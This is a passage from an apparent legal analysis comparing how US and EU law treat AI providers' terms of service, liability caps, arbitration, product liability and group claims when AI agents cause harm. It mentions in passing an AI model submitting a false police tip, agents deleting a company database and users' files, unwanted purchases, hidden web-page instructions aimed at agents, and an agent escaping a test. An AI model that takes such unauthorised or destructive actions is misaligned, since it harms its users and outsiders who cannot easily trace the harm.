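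All of this depends on whether making a sexual image of someone counts as sexual harassment under an existing federal, state or tribal law. Most harassment laws cover workplaces, schools and housing. California also covers some business and professional relationships, such as those with doctors and landlords. A stranger typing a request to a chatbot does not fit easily into any of these. But the 2022 law requires a judge to decide whether it applies, even if the contract gives that question to an arbitrator.

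### Making the user pay for the outsider's claim

The terms can't limit what a complete outsider claims from the provider, but the provider can use them to recover the money from its user. In July 2026 xAI sued a South Carolina man, accusing him of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, described the case as the first of its kind and noted that the company was also facing lawsuits seeking to hold it responsible. xAI wants the court to enforce the indemnity in its terms and make the man cover the cost of lawsuits by his alleged victims, according to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User*.

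The victims lose nothing directly if the company wins, because they are not parties to the case and a finding that the man alone was responsible would not bind them. The company probably won't recover much from one man, so the lawsuit may be more useful to it as a public statement that the blame belongs to the person who typed the request.

### A false police tip

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed in October that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. The police system marked the tip as spam, so it seems to have done little damage. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The police had no contract with Anthropic over the model's actions, and there was no outside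 customer to hold responsible under the terms of service.

Suppose the tip had named an innocent person, and detectives had searched that person's home. The person could sue Anthropic in open court, ask for a jury, join with others in the same position and claim the full loss. Anthropic's terms would not apply unless the person also used Claude, in which case Anthropic might argue that they covered the dispute.

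Winning would still be difficult. The person would have to show that Anthropic owed them a duty of care, and many states restrict negligence claims for distress without physical injury. A defamation claim would run into the legal protection that states give people who report crimes. That protection usually doesn't cover deliberate lies, but it is unclear whose knowledge would count when a model wrote the report. The city could have trouble recovering the cost of a wasted investigation, because US courts often refuse to let governments charge a careless party for ordinary public services.

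The person would also have to discover that an AI system had written the tip. A user whose agent makes a mistake usually has a record of the conversation or a charge on a card. An outsider may see only the result and depend on the company to notice and report what its system did.

### When the company is the outsider

Companies also try to enforce arbitration clauses in contracts they are not party to. Federal law allows this if state contract law does, and California's rule is fairly strict. In *Kramer v. Toyota* (2013), the Ninth Circuit refused to let Toyota enforce the arbitration clauses in customers' contracts with car dealers, because the customers' claims over defective brakes did not depend on those contracts. That year it also refused to let the retailer Best Buy enforce the satellite company DirecTV's clause.

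Microsoft met the same obstacle in a lawsuit by ChatGPT users, who accused it of undermining OpenAI by forcing the company to use only Microsoft's cloud computing. In September 2026 a California federal judge refused to send the claims to arbitration but dismissed the users' antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. The refusal is consistent with *Kramer*, since the users objected to a deal between Microsoft and OpenAI, not to anything promised in ChatGPT's terms.

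The same question would arise if PocketOS sued Anthropic over the deleted database. PocketOS was using Cursor's agent, which ran on Anthropic's model, so Anthropic might want to rely on Cursor's terms. Under *Kramer*, Anthropic would have difficulty doing so if PocketOS argued only that the model was carelessly designed, but a claim that relied on Cursor's promises would be easier to send to arbitration.

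Providers can reduce this uncertainty by naming other companies in their terms. Grok's terms name X, Cursor and SpaceX, which can then argue that the contract was written partly for their benefit. The companies would still have to show that the user had accepted the terms.

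## Why EU law strikes out many of these clauses

In the United States, most people who escape a provider's terms do so by showing that the terms never bound them. A consumer in the EU can escape many of the same clauses even after admitting to clicking "accept". The main reason is *Council Directive 93/13/EEC* (1993), on EUR-Lex, known as the Unfair Contract Terms Directive. EU countries must write the directive's rules into national law and may add stronger consumer protections.

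### The unfairness test

The directive covers terms that a company drafted in advance and the consumer could not influence, which includes practically all of a provider's consumer terms. Under Article 3, such a term is unfair if it breaches good faith and creates a significant imbalance in rights and obligations to the consumer's detriment.

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, explained how to apply this test in *Aziz* (2013), a Spanish mortgage case. A judge looks for imbalance by comparing the term with the national rules that would apply without it. To assess good faith, the judge asks whether a company dealing fairly could reasonably assume the consumer would have agreed to the term in individual negotiations.

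A $100 liability cap does badly on both points. Without it, a consumer could usually claim any foreseeable loss that a breach of contract caused. And someone bargaining over an agent with access to their credit card would be unlikely to agree to bear all but $100 of the losses from its mistakes, unless perhaps the price was very low. Article 4 stops judges from reviewing the price or the main subject of the contract if the wording is plain, so a provider could argue that a warning about the agent's mistakes only describes the product. That argument is much weaker for a clause about who pays for those mistakes.

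The annex to the directive lists 17 kinds of terms that "may be regarded as unfair". The list is only a guide, but some countries have banned some of the terms on it. Irish law matters most here because Anthropic and SpaceXSI choose it for their European consumers. Ireland's *Consumer Rights Act 2022* treats some of these terms as always unfair and others as presumed unfair.

| Kind of term in the annex | Closest clause in AI terms | Status in Ireland |
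|---|---|---|
| Limits liability for a consumer's death or injury | SpaceXSI's general exclusion of personal injury | Always unfair |
| Inappropriately limits the consumer's rights when the company performs badly | Liability caps and "as is" wording | Presumed unfair |
| Hinders legal action, particularly by requiring arbitration "not covered by legal provisions" | Mandatory arbitration, as in OpenAI's US terms | Always unfair |

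According to the Irish Statute Book, a minister can, after consulting interested parties, make regulations that add to the terms presumed unfair. Without a new act, Ireland could therefore add any clause that charges consumers for purchases they never authorised their agents to make.

The annex also lists terms that let a company change the contract without a valid reason specified in the contract. An open-ended contract may still allow changes if the company gives reasonable notice and the consumer is free to end the contract. OpenAI and Anthropic broadly follow this pattern in Europe, promising at least 30 days' notice of most changes that matter to users. SpaceXSI promises only "proportionate measures, if required", to notify users.

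### What judges must do with an unfair term

Under Article 6, an unfair term does not bind the consumer, but the rest of the contract continues if it can do so without that term. In 2012 the Court of Justice held that judges must exclude unfair terms and not modify them, as Lexgo's *ECJ holds that national courts must exclude rather than modify unfair terms* reports. The Spanish bank Banesto had sued a borrower, and a judge had cut the contract's interest rate on late payments from 29% to 19%. If judges reduced excessive terms to a fair level, companies would lose little by including them.

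A judge who found a €100 cap unfair therefore could not raise it to €1,000. The cap would disappear, and ordinary national law on damages would apply. OpenAI's US terms, by contrast, provide that any invalid portion outside the arbitration section will be enforced "to the maximum extent permissible".

Consumers rarely know these rules, so judges have to raise them unprompted. The Court of Justice's *Pannon GSM Zrt. v Erzsébet Sustikné Győrfi* (2009) concerned a Hungarian phone contract that sent disputes to a court near the company's headquarters. The Court held that a judge who has the necessary facts must examine such a term even if the consumer never mentions it, and must disregard it if it is unfair, unless the consumer knows that the term isn't binding and still wants to keep it.

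The same protection extends to arbitration awards. In *Elisa María Mostaza Claro v Centro Móvil Milenium SL* (2006), a phone customer in Madrid had left her contract before the minimum period ended. The company took her to arbitration, and the arbitration body gave her ten days to refuse. She argued her case without objecting to arbitration, and told a court that the arbitration clause was unfair only after she lost. The Court of Justice ruled that the national judge must "annul that award where that agreement contains an unfair term", in the wording quoted by Freie Universität Berlin, even though she had let the ten days pass and raised the point so late. In the United States, by contrast, letting a 30-day opt-out window pass can weaken a user's challenge to an arbitration clause.

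In *Asturcom* (2009), which also arose from a mobile phone contract, the customer did even less (Dickinson 2009, *Unfair arbitration clause before the ECJ*). An arbitrator ordered Cristina Rodríguez Nogueira to pay about €670 after proceedings in which she took no part, and she did not challenge the award in time. When the company asked a court to enforce it, the Court of Justice held that the judge had to check the arbitration clause unprompted. This duty applied only if the judge had the necessary legal and factual information and national procedure allowed the same check in similar domestic cases (Mak, *Asturcom Telecomunicaciones SL v Cristina Rodríguez Nogueira*).

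The second condition makes the protection uneven. Schebesta's *Does the National Court Know European Law?* traces this unevenness to two tests for national procedure. National rules must not make EU rights practically impossible to use, and they must treat EU claims no worse than domestic ones. Spain's two-month deadline for challenging an award passed the first test because the Court did not expect judges to make up for a consumer's complete inaction. Under the second test, a consumer who ignores an arbitration is safer in a country whose judges already check awards for serious illegality.

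### The right to sue at home

The annex entry on arbitration leaves a gap, because a provider could argue that arbitration under the US Federal Arbitration Act is "covered by legal provisions" and so falls outside the entry. The EU's 2013 directive on alternative dispute resolution (ADR), which covers mediation, arbitration and similar procedures, narrows this gap. Under Article 10, an agreement to use an ADR body does not bind a consumer if it was made before the dispute arose and would take away their right to go to court. Consumers can still choose arbitration afterwards, but the result binds them only if they knew in advance that it would be binding and specifically accepted this.

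Article 10 refers to ADR bodies that national authorities have approved, so a provider using an unapproved one, such as the American company NAM, might claim that the article doesn't apply. It would be odd if choosing an unapproved arbitrator gave a company more power over consumers, and a judge would probably reach the same result as Article 10 would through the unfairness test.

The EU revised its directive on alternative dispute resolution (ADR) in December 2025, and the new rules are due to apply from 2028. They clarify that the directive covers digital services, and they require companies to reply when an ADR body contacts them, though not to take part. The European Commission closed its little-used online platform for consumer disputes in July 2025, but OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* still direct consumers to it.

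A separate regulation, Brussels I (recast), decides which country's courts can hear a case. If a company directs its business at a consumer's country, the consumer can sue it there, even if the company is based outside the EU. The company can normally sue the consumer only there. A contract can't take these rights away before a dispute arises, although it can give the consumer a choice of additional courts.

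The unfairness test leads to the same result. In the leading case, *Oceano Grupo Editorial and Salvat Editores (Judgment)*, from 2000, people had bought encyclopaedias in instalments under contracts that sent all disputes to Barcelona, where none of them lived. The Court of Justice held that a standard clause is unfair if it gives exclusive jurisdiction to the court where the seller has its main office.

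A ChatGPT user in Seville who loses €3,000 on the wrong holiday package can use the European Small Claims Procedure, because the contract is with OpenAI Ireland and the dispute crosses a border. The procedure covers claims of up to €5,000, is mostly in writing and doesn't require a lawyer. The user can file in Seville and enforce the judgment in Ireland. A US user with the same loss must choose between private arbitration and a small claims court, and OpenAI might insist on a court in San Francisco.

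European judgments are harder to enforce against a company with no assets in the EU. SpaceXSI contracts with its European users through a Nevada company, and DeepSeek is in China. A consumer who won against either in their home court might have to ask an American or Chinese court to enforce the judgment, which would make little sense for €3,000.

### When the service itself is faulty

The Digital Content Directive, 2019/770, gives consumers rights when a digital service doesn't work properly. It has applied since January 2022 and has no exception for AI. Ireland implemented it through the same 2022 act, according to RDJ LLP's *Consumer Rights Act 2022 developments and learnings over the past two years*.

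Free services can qualify if the consumer supplies personal data that the company uses for more than running the service. Ireland's unfair terms rules work similarly, and the *Guide to Unfair Terms in Contracts* from the CCPC, the Irish consumer authority, gives a social media account as an example. The free version of ChatGPT probably meets the condition, since OpenAI uses conversations to improve its models unless users opt out. The directive excludes most free open-source software, possibly including agents like OpenClaw that people install themselves.

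A service must do what the contract promises and what consumers can reasonably expect of that type of service, given the company's advertising. If a provider advertises that its agent always asks before buying, the advertisement helps define what the provider owes. In the United States, a clause making the written terms the whole agreement might defeat a claim based on that advertisement.

A general "as is" clause doesn't change this. A company can lower the standard only if it tells the consumer specifically which feature falls short and the consumer expressly and separately accepts that. While the service is running, the company also has to prove that the service was working as it should. This helps consumers, who can't see the company's logs.

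The provider's best answer might be that all current agents make some mistakes, so an occasional wrong purchase is normal for this type of service. That argument could well succeed if the agent misunderstood an ambiguous request, but it should fail if a promised confirmation step didn't appear.

The directive's remedies are a weakness. The consumer can ask the provider to fix the service and, if that fails, claim a price reduction or end the contract. These remedies return some or all of a subscription fee of perhaps €20 a month, not the €3,000. The directive leaves compensation for other losses to national law, so a user who wants the price of the holiday back needs a contract claim and a judge willing to strike out any cap that would prevent full recovery.

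### Six services under the EU test

In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined the terms that EU consumers accept for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat. They archived the documents on 6 November 2025 and answered 59 coded questions about each service. Two people coded each service independently, and an adjudicator resolved the 86 points on which they differed.

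All six services made users liable for the AI's outputs, and none promised any particular quality. Five accepted that the consumer's local law applies, while DeepSeek applied only Chinese law. DeepSeek also limited disputes to China, and Mistral limited them to France. Mistral's terms had an unusual clause forbidding the "customer" to report a "serious incident" to an authority unless AI law required it. The clause did not distinguish consumers from businesses, and it could keep a regulator from learning about a dangerous fault.

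Pandit and colleagues argue that such terms are probably unfair under the Article 3 test. Good faith requires open dealing, but five of the six services spread their terms over several documents, and the link to Copilot's terms led to a marketing page. They also see an imbalance, because the user controls only the input while the provider controls the model, its hidden instructions and the filters, yet the user alone answers for the result. The detriment is that users may lose their accounts or face claims from third parties over something they could not have prevented.

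They also match the terms to the annex. Disclaiming all promises of quality resembles limiting consumers' rights when a service performs badly, and changing the service without notice resembles altering it without a valid reason. They are most definite about DeepSeek's choice of Chinese law, which they call unfair outright because it would force EU consumers to sue in China. Article 6 supports them, because choosing the law of a non-EU country can't remove the directive's protection from a contract closely connected with the EU.

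The argument about control was made mostly with chatbots in mind, but it is stronger for agents, because an agent can act before its user has anything to check. Providers would reply that the user decided which accounts and cards the agent could reach. That is true and might justify sharing the loss, but it hardly justifies putting all of it on the user.

The count recorded who was responsible if an output broke the rules, particularly when an outsider complained, so it does not show that providers owe European users nothing. OpenAI's European terms largely favour the user on the separate question of whether a provider must compensate its own user for a service that failed. Several providers have changed their documents since the count, and in March 2026 Pandit and colleagues were still checking whether the problems remained.

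### The European versions of the terms

OpenAI has separate terms for individuals in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland and the UK. The table compares them with its US terms and with Anthropic's terms for European consumers.

| Clause | OpenAI, US | OpenAI, Europe | Anthropic, Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | "As is", no promises | Reasonable skill and care, plus the legal guarantee | "As is", apart from consumers' legal rights |
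| Liability cap | $100 or 12 months' fees, whichever is greater | None for consumers | €100 or six months' fees, whichever is greater, with exceptions |
| Losses covered | No knock-on losses or lost data | Losses caused by a breach of the terms or reasonably foreseeable | Foreseeable losses |
| Disputes | Individual arbitration or small claims court | User's local courts | Irish courts, or local courts for EEA and Swiss consumers |
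| Class actions | Banned | No ban | No ban |
| Governing law | California | Where the user lives | Irish, with local law available in local courts |
| Change of mind | No refund unless the law requires it | 14 days | 14 days |

OpenAI's European terms mostly offer the protection that EU law would impose anyway. The Seville user could argue that the agent's unwanted purchase broke OpenAI's promise to use reasonable skill, or that it was a foreseeable result of selling software that can spend money. Either would be enough to make OpenAI liable, and no cap would reduce the €3,000.

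OpenAI's European contract still includes its service terms, which hold users responsible for an agent's actions and purchases. The company could cite that clause against the Seville user, who would have to argue that it is unfair or does not cover purchases made against instructions. Article 5 helps with the second argument, because it resolves any doubt about a term's meaning in the consumer's favour.

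Anthropic made smaller changes. The liability section of its European terms omits the US exclusion of direct damages and the user's duty to cover third parties' claims. The cap remains, so someone paying €20 a month could recover at most €120. But the cap doesn't apply to death or injury caused by negligence, to fraud, or to consumers' rights to a service that is fit for purpose and as described. A user who blamed a loss on a faulty agent could therefore argue from the contract's own wording that the cap doesn't apply.

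Anthropic apparently found it practical to drop the harshest terms in Europe while keeping them in the United States. Its products are much the same in both places, which suggests that the difference is due to the law rather than the technology.

### Void clauses that stay in the contract

SpaceXSI's European terms require consumers to bring all disputes in Ireland "to the extent permitted by law", while SpaceXSI may sue them where they live. Brussels I overrides that requirement for consumers in the EU, so it stays in the contract with little legal effect. The terms also cancel the indemnity for European consumers and accept liability for foreseeable losses, but they don't expressly cancel the general $100 cap, the "as is" section, the class-action waiver or the fallback to arbitration in Texas. They also make each side bear its own arbitration costs, except as required by law. A term with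 that effect is always unfair in Ireland, according to legalguide.ie's *Unfair Terms Issues*.

Unlike a lawyer, an ordinary user would have to work out which parts to ignore from phrases like "to the extent permitted by applicable law", which appear throughout. The Court of Justice dealt with one version of this problem in a 2016 case against Amazon, when it held that a choice-of-law clause is unfair if it leads consumers to think that only the chosen law protects them. SpaceXSI's European terms now include a sentence preserving the protections of the user's home country, and X announced a similar clarification in September 2026, but neither company lists those protections.

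Companies have little reason to delete a void clause. If a judge refuses to apply it, the rest of the contract survives, and the ruling in an individual case normally binds only the two sides, so other customers still see the clause in their terms. A 2016 study by Loos and Luzak found terms at Google, Facebook and Twitter that were unlikely to pass the unfairness test, including liability limits and one-sided changes. Pandit and colleagues, who cite that study, found similar patterns in AI services nearly a decade later.

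They also argue that users may think they are bound by restrictions that don't apply to them and so give up their rights, but they did not test this. Studies of other contracts support the idea. The legal scholar Meirav Furth-Matzkin asked American tenants how they would handle problems in a rented home. Those whose lease contained an unenforceable clause were much more likely to accept costs that the law puts on the landlord. In a survey of about 11,500 American workers, Evan Starr, J.J. Prescott and Norman Bishara found that people whose contracts banned them from joining competitors changed jobs less often, even in states whose courts don't enforce such bans. Many named the ban as a reason for turning down an offer.

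The lease experiments are the closer comparison, because an AI user facing a liability cap must also decide whether to absorb a loss or demand payment, whereas the workers feared that their employers would sue them. Neither study involved AI or European consumers, so the size of the effect on AI users is unknown, though its direction is fairly clear.

### Who is left out, and who enforces the rules

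The directive protects only individuals acting outside their trade or profession. A European company in PocketOS's position, whose agent had deleted its database, could not use it. Some countries, notably Germany, review standard terms between businesses, but most business customers depend on what they negotiated. OpenAI's European terms have an addendum for business use that restores the $100 or 12-month cap, the exclusion of lost data, California law and the San Francisco courts. Organisations must also indemnify OpenAI.

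People who use one account for both work and private life are harder to classify. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that someone who signs a contract partly for work is still a consumer if work is not the predominant purpose. A teacher who occasionally uses ChatGPT for paid tutoring should keep the directive's protection regardless of the addendum. A freelance designer who uses it all day for clients would probably lose that protection. Anthropic's European consumer terms forbid business use and exclude liability for lost business.

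Enforcement depends mostly on national authorities and consumer groups. Article 7 of the directive requires member states to let them challenge standard terms even if no customer has been harmed. These challenges can work on a large scale, but slowly. The French consumer group UFC-Que Choisir sued Twitter in 2014, and a Paris court declared more than 250 clauses unfair or unlawful in 2018. Claims for compensation on behalf of many users follow different EU rules.

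EU countries must allow fines of at least 4% of a company's turnover in the countries concerned, but only in coordinated cross-border cases. They may restrict penalties for unfair terms to those that national law always treats as unfair, or to companies that keep using a term after a final ruling against it. A company can therefore often try an unfair clause once without risking a fine. In Ireland, section 7 of the 2022 act creates offences for representations that purport to restrict consumers' rights, which might cover some void clauses.

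No court or consumer authority appears to have struck down an AI provider's terms under the directive so far. In the nearest case, Italy's competition and consumer authority opened an investigation into DeepSeek in June 2025 for not warning users clearly enough that its chatbot could invent facts. It closed the case after the company promised better warnings. The investigation concerned misleading information and did not address DeepSeek's choice of Chinese law.

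## EU product liability and collective claims, with the same harms compared in both systems

Striking out an unfair clause removes an obstacle, but the consumer still needs a rule that makes the company pay and a way to prove what went wrong. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), provides both for some harms. It replaces a 1985 directive and covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The original start date was a day later, but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed it.

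### When an AI agent is a defective product

The directive's definition of a product includes software, whether the customer installs it or uses it online, and its preamble mentions AI systems. If a defect causes a harm the directive covers, the manufacturer must pay for it, even if the manufacturer was careful. US courts still disagree about whether software is a product.

However, information is not a product. An Austrian newspaper column mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was hurt. In 2021 the Court of Justice held that the mistake did not make the newspaper a defective product. A provider could argue that a chatbot's words are information too, but that argument is weak when an agent has deleted a folder or ordered the wrong dose of a medicine.

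A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people in general are entitled to expect. According to the preamble, which judges use to interpret the articles, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour also remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Anthropic's notice that Claude's actions may not "operate as you intended" would therefore not be a defence by itself.

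Under EU product liability law, a product is defective if it is unsafe, not if it merely works badly, so an agent that books the wrong hotel is probably not defective.

A provider also can't reduce what it owes by blaming an outsider who exploited a weakness in its product, such as a hacker who hides instructions for agents in a web page. It can ask for a reduction if the injured person was careless. The terms of service might still matter here, because a provider could cite its clause on supervising the agent as evidence of what a careful user would have done.

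### Who has to pay

The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer, and so does a company that puts its own name on someone else's system. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) warns that companies selling agents under their own brand will be liable for injuries even without fault, though not for lost money. A European shop that put its own name on an assistant built on Google's Gemini, as Target does in the United States, would face this liability.

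The maker of a defective component is liable along with the maker of the product, and the injured person can claim the full amount from either. If Claude were the defective part of a Cursor agent, someone the agent injured could sue Anthropic without any dispute over whose contract applied. Anthropic would avoid liability if it proved that the fault lay in Cursor's design or instructions.

When the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. This works well for a kettle, but less well for software that people use directly from a foreign server. SpaceXSI serves European users from Nevada, so those users might not find an importer to sue, although a representative appointed under another EU law might count as an authorised representative.

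Any individual can claim, including someone who never accepted the provider's terms. Article 15 forbids contract terms that limit or exclude this liability, and member states can't cap it either. Contractual caps, "as is" wording and negligence waivers therefore have no effect on these claims, and a court doesn't have to decide whether they are unfair.

### Proving the defect

Suppose a consumer asks an agent to tidy a laptop and the agent deletes ten years of family photographs. The consumer still has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but two sets of rules make this easier.

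The first is a duty to disclose evidence. Once the consumer has shown that the claim is plausible, the court must order the provider to hand over relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, and it can require the provider to present technical material in an understandable form. This is a large change in many European countries, where parties have traditionally had little access to each other's files.

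The second is a set of presumptions, all of which the provider can try to rebut. The court presumes a defect in these situations:

- The provider failed to disclose the evidence.
- The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage.

The court also presumes that the defect caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or the causal link is likely. The preamble cites machine learning as an example of such complexity and states that a claimant doesn't have to explain how an AI system works.

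An agent that deletes photographs when asked to sort them looks like an obvious malfunction. The presumption of defectiveness is less helpful if the instruction was "remove what I don't need", since the agent might have done roughly what the words allowed. The provider would then rely on its logs, and the duty to disclose evidence would matter more.

National laws are already diverging on these points. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025) report in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* that Denmark's bill expressly lets courts order a company to compile new documents from existing information. Finland's bill lets courts decide only how a company presents existing evidence, and rules out fines for refusing. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) finds that Finland and Sweden set a lower bar than "excessive difficulties", which might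 conflict with the directive because it generally forbids stricter or looser national rules. According to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU’s New Product Liability Directive*, the European Justice Forum, which represents companies, has asked the Commission to clarify the presumptions.

### Harms the directive leaves out

The directive covers death, physical injury, property damage, the destruction of personal data and medically recognised psychological harm, but not ordinary distress. It also abolishes the €500 that consumers previously had to bear themselves for property damage (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

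For users of agents, the directive's most important omission is pure economic loss. The $3,000 holiday and Fowler's eggs involved no injury, damaged property or lost data, so their buyers cannot claim under the directive. They have to claim under national contract or fault law, which the directive leaves in place.

Businesses can't claim at all, so a European PocketOS would be no better protected than the American one. Freelancers can claim for damage to a laptop they use partly for private purposes, but not for the loss of data they use for work, even occasionally. A photographer whose agent deleted family pictures that were also in a professional portfolio therefore couldn't claim for the pictures.

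The third gap is *undiscoverable defects*. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that no one could have discovered the defect using the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available, regardless of what the company itself knew. This test covers the whole period in which the manufacturer controls the product, and a company that can update its agent remains in control. The defence could therefore fail if the defect becomes discoverable after release, while the company can still update the agent.

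How this defence applies to AI will depend on how judges define the defect. A provider would say that nobody could have predicted this deletion. The consumer would answer that everyone has known since at least the Replit incident in 2025 that agents sometimes delete data. The consumer's description seems closer to the preamble, which refuses to excuse manufacturers for unexpected behaviour, but no court has ruled on it. Freeman and colleagues list nine countries that are keeping the defence, including Germany and the Netherlands, while Finland still does not allow it.

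For the first few years, providers may also argue that the new rules don't apply to their agents. A product that reached the market before 9 December 2026 stays under the 1985 directive, which does not mention software or lost data. ChatGPT launched before that date. An updated product counts as new only if the update is a substantial modification, which usually means an unforeseen change in performance or purpose that also creates or increases a risk. A new ability to spend money or delete files could qualify. A slightly better model might not, and providers have an incentive to describe their updates as minor.

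### Which countries have passed the law

The directive takes effect through national laws, which were due by 9 December 2026. By late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished theirs, according to Reed Smith. Another twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress.

Germany's parliament passed its law in October (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). A Swedish parliamentary committee approved a bill in November, but it would not take effect until 1 January 2027 (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026). Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament (Januschewsky).

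In countries that are late to implement the directive, people can't rely on it directly against a company, because EU directives bind states and not private parties. Judges must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can. Someone who loses money because of the delay may be able to sue the state, but neither of these is much help to a person who has lost photographs.

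### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. It would also have let courts presume that a company's carelessness had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

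In a parliamentary debate in October 2026, the parties that support Commission president Ursula von der Leyen disagreed about reviving the AI Liability Directive. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called its withdrawal "a big mistake". Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, thought the AI Act was enough. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which the manufacturer has to pay. The Product Liability Directive already treats AI and chargers alike for that kind of harm, so her comparison supports the existing law more than the withdrawn one.

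Van Sparrentak has a stronger case when she argues that a new law should cover testing. A manufacturer can avoid product liability by proving that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. If an unreleased agent escapes from a test in California and harms someone in Europe, that person probably has to prove fault.

The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have given users of ordinary agents limited help. Most shopping and office agents are not high-risk systems, so its disclosure rule would not have applied to them. The directive would also have left each country to decide which losses to compensate, and those rules differ widely. Suppose someone's agent cancels the wrong hotel booking and a stranger loses an €800 deposit. French law makes a careless person pay for nearly any resulting loss. German law mostly limits such claims to harm to listed interests such as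 health and property, so the stranger would usually get nothing from a company that was merely careless.

### Suing as a group

European consumers usually can't start a class action themselves. Under the Representative Actions Directive (2020/1828), which has applied since June 2023, organisations approved by a member state sue for them. These are mostly consumer associations and public bodies. An organisation that wants to sue in another country must be non-profit, be independent of commercial interests and have worked to protect consumers for at least a year.

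An approved organisation can ask a court to stop an unlawful practice without first signing up consumers. It can also seek refunds or compensation. Either way, the company must have broken one of the listed EU consumer laws. These include the AI Act and the rules on unfair terms, digital services and defective products.

Member states choose how consumers join a claim for money. The Netherlands and Portugal include their residents unless they opt out, as in a US class action. Germany and Ireland require people to opt in. Consumers who live outside the court's country must always opt in.

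Funding is a bigger problem than the right to sue. Consumer groups risk paying the other side's costs and can't promise their lawyers a share of the award. Ireland generally forbids outside investors to fund lawsuits, and Germany caps a funder's share at 10% of what the company pays. If 100,000 German users each lost €31.43 to the same faulty agent and all of them registered, the funder could receive at most €314,300, which is about what proving the fault might cost. If only one in ten registered, the maximum would be €31,430. The winner recovers some costs from the loser, but few investors would take that risk, so such cases depend on consumer groups with public money.

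Most of the cases so far concern prices and privacy:

- In September 2026 the German news site ifun.de reported actions by consumer groups seeking refunds of price rises at Netflix, Apple TV and WOW.
- The Irish Council for Civil Liberties brought Ireland's first action in 2025, against Microsoft's online advertising business.
- The Dutch foundation SOMI sued TikTok and X in Germany the same year over their use of personal data.

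No organisation appears to have sued over an AI agent's actions yet. Germany would be an interesting place to bring a group claim, because its law lets businesses with fewer than ten employees and modest turnover join as if they were consumers, even though they can't use the Product Liability Directive.

### Three losses in California and Germany

The table compares a ChatGPT user in California with one in Munich. Each has paid $20 or €20 a month for a year, and the agent reached the market after the new rules began. Germany is a better comparison than Spain, where the law may take effect late.

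| Harm | Where | Forum | Ceiling on recovery | Burden of proof | Collective route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 wrong purchase | California | Individual arbitration or small claims court | $240 if the cap holds | User proves that OpenAI broke a promise | None, apart from batches of 50 in arbitration |
| | Munich | Local court | None, if the loss was foreseeable | OpenAI must show that the service worked properly | Representative action, opt-in |
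| Deleted family photographs | California | Individual arbitration or small claims court | Possibly nothing, since the terms exclude lost data; more for gross negligence | User proves breach or carelessness | None, apart from batches |
| | Munich | Local court | No cap, but mostly the cost of recovering the files | Court may presume a defect and its link to the loss | Representative action, opt-in |
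| Physical or psychological injury | California | Arbitration if OpenAI insists, otherwise a jury trial | The cap would probably fail | User proves that the design caused the injury; OpenAI may then have to justify the design | Class waiver, though courts can manage lawsuits together |
| | Munich | Local court, without a jury | None | Court may presume a defect and its link to the injury | Representative action, opt-in |

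The consumer in Munich does much better over the wrong purchase because OpenAI's European terms do not cap its liability to consumers, not because of product liability law. OpenAI could still cite its clause on agents' purchases. If the Munich user had bought the agent from a small company that went bankrupt, they would have no contract with the model developer and probably no claim against it, much as in California.

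For the photographs, the new directive gives the consumer in Munich a right that the Californian lacks, but the right may be worth little. It covers material losses, such as a specialist's bill for recovering the files, so a consumer with a backup has usually lost nothing it covers. Family pictures have no market price, and German law rarely compensates people for sentimental value, though French courts are more willing to.

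The two systems are closest on proof when someone is injured. Under a California rule from 1978, once an injured person shows that a product's design caused the harm, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. The rule applies only to products, and it is uncertain whether software counts as one. A Californian with a purely psychological injury would also find it harder to recover compensation, because US product liability law generally requires physical harm.

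A bereaved family in Munich might prove its case more easily than one in California but receive a small fraction of the money. California juries can award large amounts for pain or for the loss of a child, and they can add punitive damages. German courts have no juries in civil cases and don't award punitive damages, and their usual starting point for a close relative's grief is about €10,000. Smaller awards also make it harder to find a lawyer in Germany, because lawyers there can rarely work for a share of the money.

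Very small losses are no easier to pursue in Europe. Someone in Munich whose agent overspent on eggs would have a good claim for the full €31.43, but would first have to advance more than €100 in court fees and would recover them only by winning.

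## Do the clauses weaken the incentive to make agents safe?

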